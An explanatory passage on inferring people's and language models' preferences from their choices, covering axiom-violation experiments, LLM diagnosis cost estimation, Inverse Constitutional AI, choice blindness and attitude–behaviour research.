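Researchers can also show someone a conflict between their choices and a principle they accept, and ask which they want to change. The person then supplies the outside standard that Sen thought necessary. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 people, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates.

Participants first decided whether each of a set of rules should determine their choices between gambles. If they turned a rule down, they would make the choice themselves. Six of the rules were standard principles of rational choice, or *axioms*. One was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. Another, which Sen's cake-eating guest breaks, was that if you choose A from A, B and C, you also choose A when C is not on offer. To check that people were not just agreeing to any rule, Nielsen and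 Rehbeck included the opposite of each axiom.

Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, taken from studies in which people had often broken the axioms. For example, someone might choose a 20% chance of $10 from a set of three gambles, but prefer a 40% chance of $6 when only those two were on offer. Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had selected. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change neither. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

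On average, about 85% of participants selected each axiom as a general principle, and about 10% selected its opposite. But people who selected an axiom broke it in particular choices about as often as people who did not (30% and 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance).

When participants saw the conflicts, they responded as follows.

| Rule they had broken | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
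|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms (468 conflicts) | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Removing an unchosen option | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Opposites of the axioms (124 conflicts) | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding and because some people changed their choices in other ways. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat a revision that removes a conflict as evidence that the original decision was a mistake. On that reading, most of the mistakes were in the choices rather than in the axioms. The comparison with the opposite rules supports this, because people abandoned those rules more often than they changed their choices to fit them.

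The evidence varies widely between axioms. Dominance requires choosing a gamble that offers at least as good a chance of beating every prize level. It was the most popular axiom, selected by 90% of participants, yet they left about half of the conflicts with it unresolved. Few people would knowingly want the worse gamble, so many probably didn't understand the conflict. Tiredness may also have contributed. In a version where making your own choice instead of using a rule cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

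A second experiment, with 500 people online, gives more reason for caution. It tested only independence, which requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. People changed their choices to fit this axiom in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its opposite at the same rate. Those who scored below average on a set of reasoning puzzles changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. Some people may therefore have gone along with whatever rule was on the screen. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results make a good case that people regard some inconsistent choices as mistakes, but the case is much weaker for choices that violate independence.

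Reviewing choices has also made them more consistent in a setting closer to ordinary life. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 students at Cornell University about hypothetical retirement investments, then showed them where their answers conflicted with standard axioms. On average, the revised answers fitted almost all the axioms better. But explaining a conflict can also teach people what the researcher considers sensible, so the better fit does not prove that the students had found their true preferences. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both main approaches to testing for mistakes as involving some "education" or "preaching". Researchers can reduce this problem by including opposite rules, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, and by asking people again some weeks later.

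### Measuring beliefs separately

Asking Farid one question about the risk would have revealed his mistake. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used this approach to study three language models from 2025, one of them at two levels of reasoning. The models saw descriptions of patients in four medical tasks, such as diagnosing diabetes or heart disease. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had the condition and, in a separate prompt, either diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy or deferred the decision.

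The researchers then estimated the penalty each model assigned to a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. Suppose the penalties are 1, 5 and 0.5. A diagnosis of "ill" then has an expected penalty equal to the probability that the patient is healthy, and a diagnosis of "healthy" has an expected penalty of 5 times the probability that the patient is ill.

| Believed chance of illness | Cost of "ill" | Cost of "healthy" | Cost of deferring | Cheapest |
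|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.50 | "Healthy" |

Yamin and colleagues used a logit formula to estimate, from each language model's actual decisions, how much weight it gives to each kind of error, so only the ratios between the weights are meaningful. The ratios also depend on the probabilities the model is assumed to believe. A model that answers "ill" rather than "healthy" at a 20% chance of illness treats a missed illness as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If it actually acted on a belief of 10%, the ratio would be at least nine.

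The estimates were robust to random errors in the reported beliefs, since noise that shifted those beliefs by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratios by at most 2.5%. There could still be a consistent gap between the probabilities a model reports and the ones that guide its decisions, but Yamin and colleagues got similar results when they asked for the probabilities in other ways, which makes such a gap less likely.

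They then checked how often each decision was the best one given the model's reported belief and either the fitted costs or the model's stated costs.

| Model | Fitted costs | Model's stated costs | Fitted costs, after supplying the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 90.6% |
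| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 98.8% |

The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions. Even so, the stated costs predicted most of the models' behaviour poorly. The fitted costs' high scores also need careful interpretation, because in some tasks the models deferred almost every time. A very low cost of deferral easily explains such decisions, but they contain little information about how a model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

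If beliefs and preferences are separate, changing one should not change the other. Yamin and colleagues tested this by telling the models which costs to use and, separately, by giving them the true probabilities. For each change, they predicted how much the decisions would improve, measured by the total cost of errors and deferrals. When they told the models which costs to use, the predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they based the predictions on the costs implied by the models' new decisions. Much of the shortfall therefore arose because the models had only partly adopted the costs they were given.

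The result was different when the prompt gave the models the true probabilities. Predictions that held the fitted costs constant had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. When Yamin and colleagues let the costs change too, the correlation rose to 0.75. The models acted as if the cost of deferring had risen relative to the cost of an error, so information meant to correct their beliefs also changed their apparent preferences. Similarly, if Farid leaves the quarry after reading the notice, he may have learned how large the risk is, or the notice may have made him more afraid of dying.

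## Turning choices into principles in words

Most people find a table of weights hard to read and harder to dispute, while a principle in words is easier to check, correct or pass on. But several principles can fit the same choices, as two rules fitted Anna's train bookings, and people can apply the same words in different ways.

Suppose Hugo compares answers from an AI system. He sees two answers to the same question at a time and picks the better one.

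| Pair | Answer A | Answer B | Hugo picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 words, with an example | 80 words, no example | A |
| 2 | 60 words, no example | 150 words, with an example | B |
| 3 | 90 words, no example | 220 words, with an example | B |
| 4 | 180 words, with an example | 120 words, no example | A |

"Pick the longer answer" and "pick the answer with an example" both fit all four choices. The two rules predict opposite choices if the next pair is a 70-word answer with an example and a 200-word answer without one.

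Other rules match Hugo's choices by luck. A rule that has nothing to do with how he judges answers has a 1 in 16 chance of matching four choices, so if a researcher tried 400 such rules, about 25 would match. With ten choices, the chance falls to 1 in 1,024, and we would expect fewer than one of the 400 to match. More choices therefore eliminate rules that match by luck, but they can't show whether Hugo prefers longer answers or answers with examples if the longer answer always has the example.

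Even a rule that predicts all of Hugo's choices, including held-out ones, may not be the rule Hugo followed. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume that the student wanted small classes or a liberal arts education, not a university that comes early in the alphabet. The choice fits both explanations, so our assumption rests on our experience of students. Choices alone can't show that a principle was Hugo's reason, and the same problem arises when inferring rewards from behaviour.

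### Inverse Constitutional AI

AI companies collect millions of choices like Hugo's to train and rank language models, and would like to know what rules the choices contain. In a training method called Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, known as a *constitution*, and a language model uses it to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the other direction. They start with people's choices and look for a short constitution that would let a language model reproduce them. Their method has five steps:

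1. A language model sees one pair of answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for each pair, using two differently worded prompts by default to get a wider range of principles.
2. A program converts each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups principles with similar numbers.
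3. The program keeps one principle from each group, picked at random, and discards the rest as duplicates.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It answers that the principle favours the first text, favours the second, or isn't relevant.
5. The program discards principles that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs or that are wrong more often than right. It ranks the others by their number of correct answers minus their number of incorrect ones, and keeps the top few.

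To check the result, the researchers give a language model the constitution and ask it to choose between the answers in new pairs.

Findeis and colleagues first tried this on artificial choices that followed three known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions often came close to the rules. They then used AlpacaEval, a set of human choices between answers to instructions, taking 65 pairs to find the principles and another 65 to test them. The language model GPT-4o predicted the choices about as well without a constitution as with one. It had probably already learned what most people like, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the principles were right.

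For a harder test, the researchers reversed all the human choices. GPT-4o then agreed with 27% of the reversed choices when it picked the answer it thought better, and with 66% when it followed a constitution. The constitutions clearly contained information about the choices, but reversing GPT-4o's usual picks would have scored about 73%, so a single principle such as "pick the worse answer" could have done as well. The test shows that the method can detect the general direction of people's preferences, but not that it can identify their particular reasons.

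The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Results got worst without the testing and filtering, and constitutions for reversed choices then did no better than guessing. A language model can easily propose a plausible explanation for any choice, so most of the evidence for a principle comes from testing it on other choices.

### Coverage, accuracy and reconstruction

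*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures for these tests. *Coverage* is the share of pairs to which a principle applies. *Accuracy* is the share of those pairs in which the principle favours the answer the person chose. *Reconstruction accuracy* is the share of all pairs in which the whole list of principles, applied by a given method, gives the answer the person chose. Researchers should measure reconstruction accuracy on held-out choices.

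A principle can have high coverage but low accuracy, or the reverse. Findeis and colleagues tested two unflattering principles on 7,490 choices from PRISM, a collection of conversations with AI systems, often about values or controversial topics. The last three columns are calculated from their figures.

| Principle | Coverage | Accuracy | Right, per 100 pairs | Wrong, per 100 pairs | Difference |
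|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the overly long answer | 96.9% | 57.7% | 56 | 41 | 15 |
| Pick the answer with a numbered list | 17.7% | 71.6% | 13 | 5 | 8 |

The method ranks principles by the difference, so the one about length would come first even though it is wrong much more often. Probably few people wanted an overly long answer, but longer answers may have contained more of what they did want, as in Hugo's four pairs. Findeis and colleagues say that their principles correlate with people's choices but may not be the reasons for them.

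When a principle applies to few pairs, high accuracy is often luck. In one of Clifford and colleagues' runs on AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to 0.4% of the 520 training pairs, or about two pairs, and predicted both correctly. At least half of the principles applied to none of the 128 test pairs. Among those that applied to any, median accuracy was about 60%, down from 100% on the training pairs.

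Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, traced this problem to the first step, in which the language model sees only one pair at a time. One principle it proposed was to favour answers that engage with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They asked the model for more general principles and kept the most typical principle in each group instead of a random one. In a second version, they also grouped similar pairs beforehand and had the model explain three pairs at a time.

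The second version raised accuracy on held-out choices from 71.2% to 76.2% for pairs with a clear difference in quality. It barely changed accuracy on an ordinary set of choices about harmful requests, from 60.65% to 60.75%. A list of irrelevant principles, including one about cats and dogs, scored 56.6% on the same choices, so the extracted principles added only about four points.

There may have been little more to find. The choices came from a larger dataset, and *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) notes that the researchers who collected it agreed with their annotators only 63% of the time. When people disagree this much about which answer is better, no short list of shared principles can predict most of their choices.

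### When principles conflict

Most lists of principles include no rule for cases where two of them lead to different answers. Suppose a researcher has three principles for Hugo and knows from tests on earlier choices how often each is right.

| Principle | Accuracy | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the answer with an example | 70% | A |
| Pick the friendlier answer | 60% | B |
| Pick the answer with simpler words | 60% | B |

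Under *majority vote*, B wins two to one. Under *priority order*, only the most accurate principle that applies counts, so A wins. Both are sensible ways to use the list, which includes no rule for choosing between them.

The researcher could instead weigh the principles by their accuracy. If Hugo prefers A, the example principle is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.112. If he prefers B, the example principle is wrong and the other two are right, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.108. If A and B were equally likely to begin with, the chance that he prefers A is 0.112 / (0.112 + 0.108), or 51%.

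This result is fragile. If the two weaker principles were right 62% of the time instead of 60%, the chance that Hugo prefers A would fall to 47%, and the prediction would change to B. The calculation also assumes that the principles' errors are independent. If the friendlier answer always has the simpler words, the two weaker principles provide only one piece of evidence, and the chance that he prefers A rises to 61%. A majority vote would still count them as two votes for B, so it matters that the method removes duplicates.

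Clifford and colleagues measured how much the method of applying the principles matters. They used AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from AI systems. They ran the whole procedure on each dataset with six language models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4-mini, which gave 18 combinations. They then applied each list of principles in several ways, including giving it to a language model without specifying how to use it. The table shows average reconstruction accuracy on held-out choices, with margins of error of about two or three points.

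| Way of applying the principles | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority order | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model was 3.8 points more accurate than the majority vote, but the two made the same choice in only 73.4% of pairs. Exactly one method is right whenever they disagree, so the language model alone must have been right in 15.2% of all pairs and the majority vote alone in 11.4%.

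Some of the language model's accuracy may come from what it had already learned about good answers, which it could use to fill gaps in the list of principles. A majority vote can use only what the list contains. The model's advantage therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it applied the principles better.

A *decision tree* is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that can be used to combine principles. Clifford and colleagues show that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote among *d* principles exactly, where *d* is odd. For 29 principles, that is 2^14, or 16,384. A tree small enough to read can represent a priority order, but not the combined weight of many weak considerations.

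### What refinement improves

The refined principles in the table come from a modified version of the method. Clifford and colleagues tested each proposed principle on up to 100 pairs and soon dropped those that rarely applied or were often wrong. When a principle was only moderately accurate, they showed the language model pairs where the principle had succeeded and others where it had failed, and asked for a better wording. The original lists included principles such as picking the answer with more specific hashtags. The refined principles were broader and often contained an exception, such as preferring specific details unless the user asks for brevity.

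Refinement raised agreement between the language model and the majority vote from 73.4% to 78.4%. The majority vote also became about as accurate as the language model, so a researcher could use the majority vote, which anyone can check, and lose little accuracy. The language model's accuracy rose by only one point, which is within the margin of error.

Refining the principles barely changed how often different language models interpreted them the same way. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time for the original principles and 73.0% for the refined ones. A single model that applied the original principles twice disagreed with itself 19.5% of the time, so only about 8 of the 27.8 percentage points of disagreement between models on those principles seem to come from differences between the models.

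Agreement also varied widely around the average. Pairings that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, agreed on the original principles 65% to 67% of the time, while DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed 79.9% of the time. Capable models may therefore understand a principle similarly, although each is somewhat inconsistent in applying it.

Different models also propose different principles for the same choices. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1's list included expressing understanding of the user's concern and fully embodying a character's traits, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. The lists predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices, respectively. Clifford and colleagues selected this example because the scores were so close, so it can't be used to estimate how often scores are this close. But the example shows that a good score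 on held-out choices isn't enough to identify one list as the explanation. Two lists with these scores could make opposite predictions for up to 68% of the pairs, if each were wrong only where the other was right.

### Asking people for their reasons

Psychologists have long doubted that asking someone like Hugo which principle he followed is a good way to find out. Wu describes a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. They talked about differences in the stockings instead.

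Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had rejected.

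People noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. The figure was at most 26% when it included those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Independent raters found the reasons for switched choices as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real ones. Some people gave reasons that could only be about the photograph they had been given instead, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, while others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice.

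Moral opinions were vulnerable too. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the wording of two statements but left the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

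In this experiment, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters read what participants said, without knowing their original answers, and judged that 53% had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once. People with stronger views on a statement were more likely to notice a reversal, but they still accepted 31% of reversals when their original rating was at either end of the scale.

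Wu tried the same thing with choices like Hugo's. Fifty people compared AI answers and explained their choices, but the explanation page sometimes showed the answer they had rejected. They objected to only 9% of 200 switches. One person had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, the person praised it as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

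### How far choice blindness goes

People may notice a switch and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, with 64 people who chose between pictures on a computer. Participants immediately reported 56% of the switches with colour photographs and 60% with faces. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet showing every pair.

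| Pictures | Switches not reported at the time | Of these, recognised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | 138 | 115 (83%) |
| Black-and-white faces | 68 | 20 (29%) |

Participants' pupils also widened more after switches than after ordinary trials, even when they said nothing, which suggests that the switches surprised them. Many later said they had thought that they pressed the wrong key or that the switches were part of the experiment.

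Grassi and colleagues estimate from the combined figures that people had noticed about 65% of the switches they did not report. Most of that evidence comes from the colour photographs, and the figure was much lower for faces, which are closer to the original experiment. People may also have guessed some of the faces they seemed to recognise, since participants wrongly picked out about two unswitched pairs each. But people easily forget unfamiliar faces, so failing to pick one out later doesn't prove that they missed the switch. A card trick may also persuade people that they misremember their choice, while people can easily suspect a computer error.

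Some people notice a switch but don't mention it. This weakens the claim that people don't know what they chose, but it doesn't make their explanations more trustworthy. In the photograph experiment, ten people never reported a switch during the task but recognised most of the switches later. Eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. If people can make up reasons for a choice they know they didn't make, a researcher can't judge a reason by how convincing it sounds.

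These experiments don't show that people usually invent reasons for their real choices. Someone explaining a switched choice has no true reason to give, but Hugo may well know that he likes examples. To check whether he does, a researcher can test whether his explanation improves predictions of his other choices.

Wojtowicz and colleagues did this in two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. They first had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option and condense them into ten features, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. After a participant made a choice, the computer showed them an inference about their preferences, for example that they love emotional films, which they could confirm or correct. The computer then fitted weights to explain the choices while staying close to the corrected statements.

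Using the ten features improved predictions of held-out choices, and people's corrections could improve them further. People also preferred the resulting descriptions of their preferences. The better predictions suggest that people know something about their preferences that a few choices don't reveal. People's approval of the descriptions is weaker evidence, since people in the choice blindness experiments also accepted false descriptions of what they had chosen.

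### Testing a proposed principle

Suppose Hugo says he picks answers with examples. The researcher should first compare the principle's accuracy on held-out choices with that of guessing. If a language model applies the principle, the researcher should also test the model with no principle and with an irrelevant one. Small differences mean little, because an accuracy of 65% on 400 pairs has a typical error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 400), or 2.4 points, and on 65 pairs the error rises to 5.9 points.

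The researcher also needs pairs in which the principle and its main rival disagree, such as a short answer with an example and a long one without. A few such pairs can be enough to decide between the two. Suppose Hugo follows his rule, whichever it is, 80% of the time, and he picks the answer with the example in 8 of 10 such pairs. That result is about 4,100 times as likely if he follows the example rule as if he follows the length rule, since (0.8 / 0.2)^6 ≈ 4,100.

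To test whether examples cause Hugo's choices, the researcher can replace the example in an answer with other relevant text of the same length and see whether he picks that answer less often. If he does, the example made a difference. But he may value something the example provides, such as clarity, rather than the example itself, so the researcher could also make an answer clearer without adding an example and see whether he picks it more often.

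The wording should be tested separately by having two people who haven't seen Hugo's choices apply the principle to the same new pairs. If they often disagree about what counts as an example, the principle is too vague. The principle should also cover conflicts with his other principles, as "pick the answer with an example unless it gets a fact wrong" does.

Finally, the researcher can show Hugo the principle, mixed with some opposite ones as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, and ask which he accepts. He might reject a principle that predicts his choices well. If the length rule passes every other test but Hugo says length shouldn't matter, the rule may describe a habit he would rather not have. An AI system that learned the rule from his choices would keep giving him longer answers.

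## Testing whether stated values predict later behaviour

A researcher can test Anna's questionnaire answers much as they would test Hugo's principle, by comparing them with something she does afterwards. Psychologists have compared statements with behaviour since the 1930s, mostly for attitudes and intentions and less often for broad values. The correlations they found range from about zero to above 0.9, and much of that variation comes from how they set up the tests.

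### What a fair test needs

The statement has to come before the behaviour. If Anna fills in the questionnaire after a train journey, the journey itself may lead her to say that she cares about nature. Her answer would match the trip without having predicted it.

The researcher also needs a record of what the person did, such as a ticket sale, because someone who wants to seem consistent may adjust both her stated values and her account of her behaviour. In 2001, Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner reviewed 185 studies of the theory of planned behaviour. The theory accounted for 31% of the variance in behaviour when people reported their own, but only 21% when researchers observed it or measured it objectively. Newer evidence on energy saving is less clear. *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior* (2021) reports that attitudes correlated 0.31 with self-reported behaviour and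 0.34 with actual behaviour, but the plausible range for the second figure runs from −0.10 to 0.67, so the two correlations could still differ widely.

Finally, the statement and the behaviour have to be about the same thing. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, who developed much of the theory, proposed matching them on four elements.

| Element | "Protecting nature is important to me" | "I will take the train to my sister's in May" |
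|---|---|---|
| Action | Protecting, by any means | Taking |
| Target | Nature | The train |
| Context | Anywhere | A visit to her sister |
| Time | Always | May |

Asking people whether they will do something can make them slightly more likely to do it, according to *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others). The effect was stronger for easy and socially desirable acts, and when little time passed between the question and the behaviour. Researchers could measure this effect by including a comparison group that is never asked the question.

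### LaPiere's hotels and Wicker's review

In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was common in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the country with a young Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to all of them to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

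This study is a weak test of whether attitudes predict behaviour, though textbooks often present it as proof that they don't. The behaviour came before the statements, and about half the businesses never replied. The person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. The question also concerned Chinese guests in general, while the staff had met two particular people, accompanied by a white American.

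LaPiere was mainly criticising questionnaires. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, quotes his remark that social attitudes are "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation". Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later readers misunderstood him. LaPiere used "attitude" to mean a tendency to act in a certain way, so the gap he found was between people's true attitudes and their answers to a questionnaire. This explains what he meant, but it doesn't help researchers predict behaviour when they have only questionnaire answers.

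At first, better-designed studies also found only a weak link between attitudes and behaviour. A 1969 review by the psychologist Allan Wicker reported that correlations between the two were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero.

### Matching the question to the behaviour

Ajzen and Fishbein argued in 1977 that many of these studies asked about one thing and observed another. In their review, general attitudes failed to predict a specific act in 26 of 27 cases, while closely matched and well-measured attitudes predicted it in all 26.

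Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard showed in 1979 how much the wording of a question about attitudes affects how well the answers predict behaviour. They asked 244 women about their attitudes to contraception, and two years later asked whether they had used the pill.

| Attitude towards | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
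| Using birth control pills during the next two years | 0.57 |

The women reported their own behaviour, which may have raised all four correlations but doesn't explain the differences between them. Most of the improvement came from naming the product and then the act. Adding the period made little difference.

In 1995, Stephen Kraus pooled 88 studies that had measured attitudes before behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.38. In eight of them, researchers had compared how well general and specific attitudes predicted the same act. The average correlation was 0.13 for general attitudes and 0.54 for specific ones, which means they explained 2% and 29% of the variance in behaviour. Attitudes also predicted behaviour better when people were certain of them or had direct experience of what they were judging.

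Researchers are now routinely advised to match the attitude they measure to the behaviour they want to predict. *Attitude theory and measurement in implementation science* (2021) points out that people's attitudes to doctors or health policy will not predict whether they get a flu vaccination. Yet Hagger and Hamilton (2025), in *Progress on theory of planned behavior research*, note that earlier meta-analyses of the theory in health research had not tested whether closer matching improves its predictions. They are now scoring studies of physical activity by how many of the four elements match.

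Matching a question to one behaviour makes it useful for fewer purposes. If Anna says she will take the train to her sister's in May, we learn a lot about that trip but little about how she will heat her house. Her answer about nature is weak evidence about both.

### How well intentions predict behaviour

Intentions are usually the best-matched statements because they are about a particular action. In 2002, Paschal Sheeran combined earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour. *Meta-Analysis of the Reasoned Action Approach (RAA) to Understanding Health Behaviors* (2016) also found medium to large correlations between a behaviour and people's intention to do it, their confidence that they could, and their expectation that it would be pleasant.

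Hagger and Hamilton write that intentions predict behaviour better when less time passes between the two, and when people feel in control of the behaviour. Hagger and colleagues found the effect of feeling in control by pooling 39 tests covering ten health behaviours.

Studies of voting can give very different results even when the question seems to match the behaviour well. In *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, Kaiser and Wilson (2019) analysed a survey of the 1984 American presidential election. Among 1,269 people, the correlation between the candidate they intended to vote for and the one they later said they had voted for was 0.91. If the candidates' shares were the same both times, about 96% of these people reported voting as they had planned. In Rogers and Aida's data on the 2008 election, the correlation between saying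 "almost certain to vote" and having a recorded vote works out at only 0.16.

The two figures measure different things. The 1984 comparison covers which candidate people chose and leaves out anyone who stayed at home, which is a common way of failing to carry out a plan to vote. It also relies on people's own reports. In 2008, 84% of people gave the same answer, so the answers could barely separate voters from non-voters.

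### What changing an intention does

A correlation doesn't show that the intention produced the behaviour. Anna may both intend to take the train and take it just because she always has. To test whether intentions change behaviour, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments in 2006 in which researchers had randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened an intention. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the comparison group on intention and about 64% on behaviour.

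The experimental results are close to what the correlations would imply, although Webb and Sheeran concluded that intentions control behaviour much less than the correlations had suggested. If the whole correlation of 0.53 were due to intentions causing behaviour, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations would raise behaviour by 0.53 × 0.66, or 0.35 standard deviations, almost exactly what the experiments found. Some treatments may also have changed behaviour in other ways, for example by teaching a skill, so intentions need not account for the whole effect.

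Later work is consistent with this. Hagger and Hamilton describe a meta-analysis limited to experiments that had changed the attitude or belief they targeted. Both intentions and behaviour changed, and intentions changed more.

### Broad values and everyday acts

Research on broad values has mostly relied on weaker tests. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior: Strength and Structure of Relations*, chose common acts that should express each of Schwartz's ten values and compared how often people did them with how important those people rated the value. The relation was strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. The data on behaviour came from the people themselves or from others who knew them, not from records.

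Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain some of these differences. If nearly everyone visits a sick friend because others expect it, we can't tell who values benevolence most from who visits. Few norms require people to try risky sports, so those who do are more likely to want the excitement.

Researchers who choose acts because they fit a value are more likely to find high correlations. Instead, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, used a ready-made list of 209 everyday acts. They asked 703 people in Poland how often they had done each act in the past year, then measured their values about two weeks later with the 57-portrait questionnaire. Most correlations between values and acts were weak after allowing for age and gender.

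| Act | Value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Listened to or watched a religious programme | Tradition | 0.37 |
| Bought a book | Self-direction in thought | 0.32 |
| Changed a habit to help the environment | Concern for nature | 0.25 |
| Used public transport | Concern for nature | 0.05 |
| Gave money to charity | Caring for people close to oneself | −0.01 |

The figure for public transport suggests that Anna's answer about nature would be a poor guide to her trips. But the highest answer on the scale was "more than ten times", so someone who took a bus once a month gave the same answer as someone who took one every day. People also reported their past behaviour before they rated their values, so the study wasn't prospective. Skimina and colleagues argue that the order matters little because values are fairly stable. That is reasonable, but what people did during the year could still have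 influenced the values they reported at the end of it.

In a second study, Skimina and colleagues used an app to ask 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them while they did it. This avoids errors in remembering a whole year, but it doesn't test prediction, because people rated the values after the act and may have picked ones that made sense of it, as people in the choice blindness experiments did with their reasons. Participants said that 4,254 of their 13,873 activities, or 31%, had been imposed by other people or by circumstances. Skimina and colleagues left these out, but a researcher who wants to predict everything a person does would have to include them.

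A single correlation can also hide differences between people. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) estimated the correlation at different levels of a value's importance. It was stronger among people who rated the value highly than among those who rated it low, even for behaviour that circumstances restrict, such as how much people spend on clothes and shoes. Anna's high rating for nature may therefore predict her behaviour better than a low rating would. Someone who doesn't care about nature might take the train or the plane for many other reasons. However, the behaviour was again self-reported, and people who prize a value may be quicker to remember or exaggerate acts that fit it, which could produce the same pattern.

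### Values and votes

Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen (2024), in *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries*, studied voting, which is harder for people to describe in a flattering way. They used European Social Survey answers from 20,464 voters, who had completed the 21-portrait questionnaire and named the party they voted for in the last national election. Political scientists had separately rated each party's positions, so respondents did not have to judge how liberal or left-wing their vote was.

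| Position of the chosen party | Variance shared with the ten values | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural issues, from liberal to traditional | 8% | 0.28 |
| Economic issues, from left to right | 4% | 0.20 |
| Opposition to elites | 1% | 0.10 |

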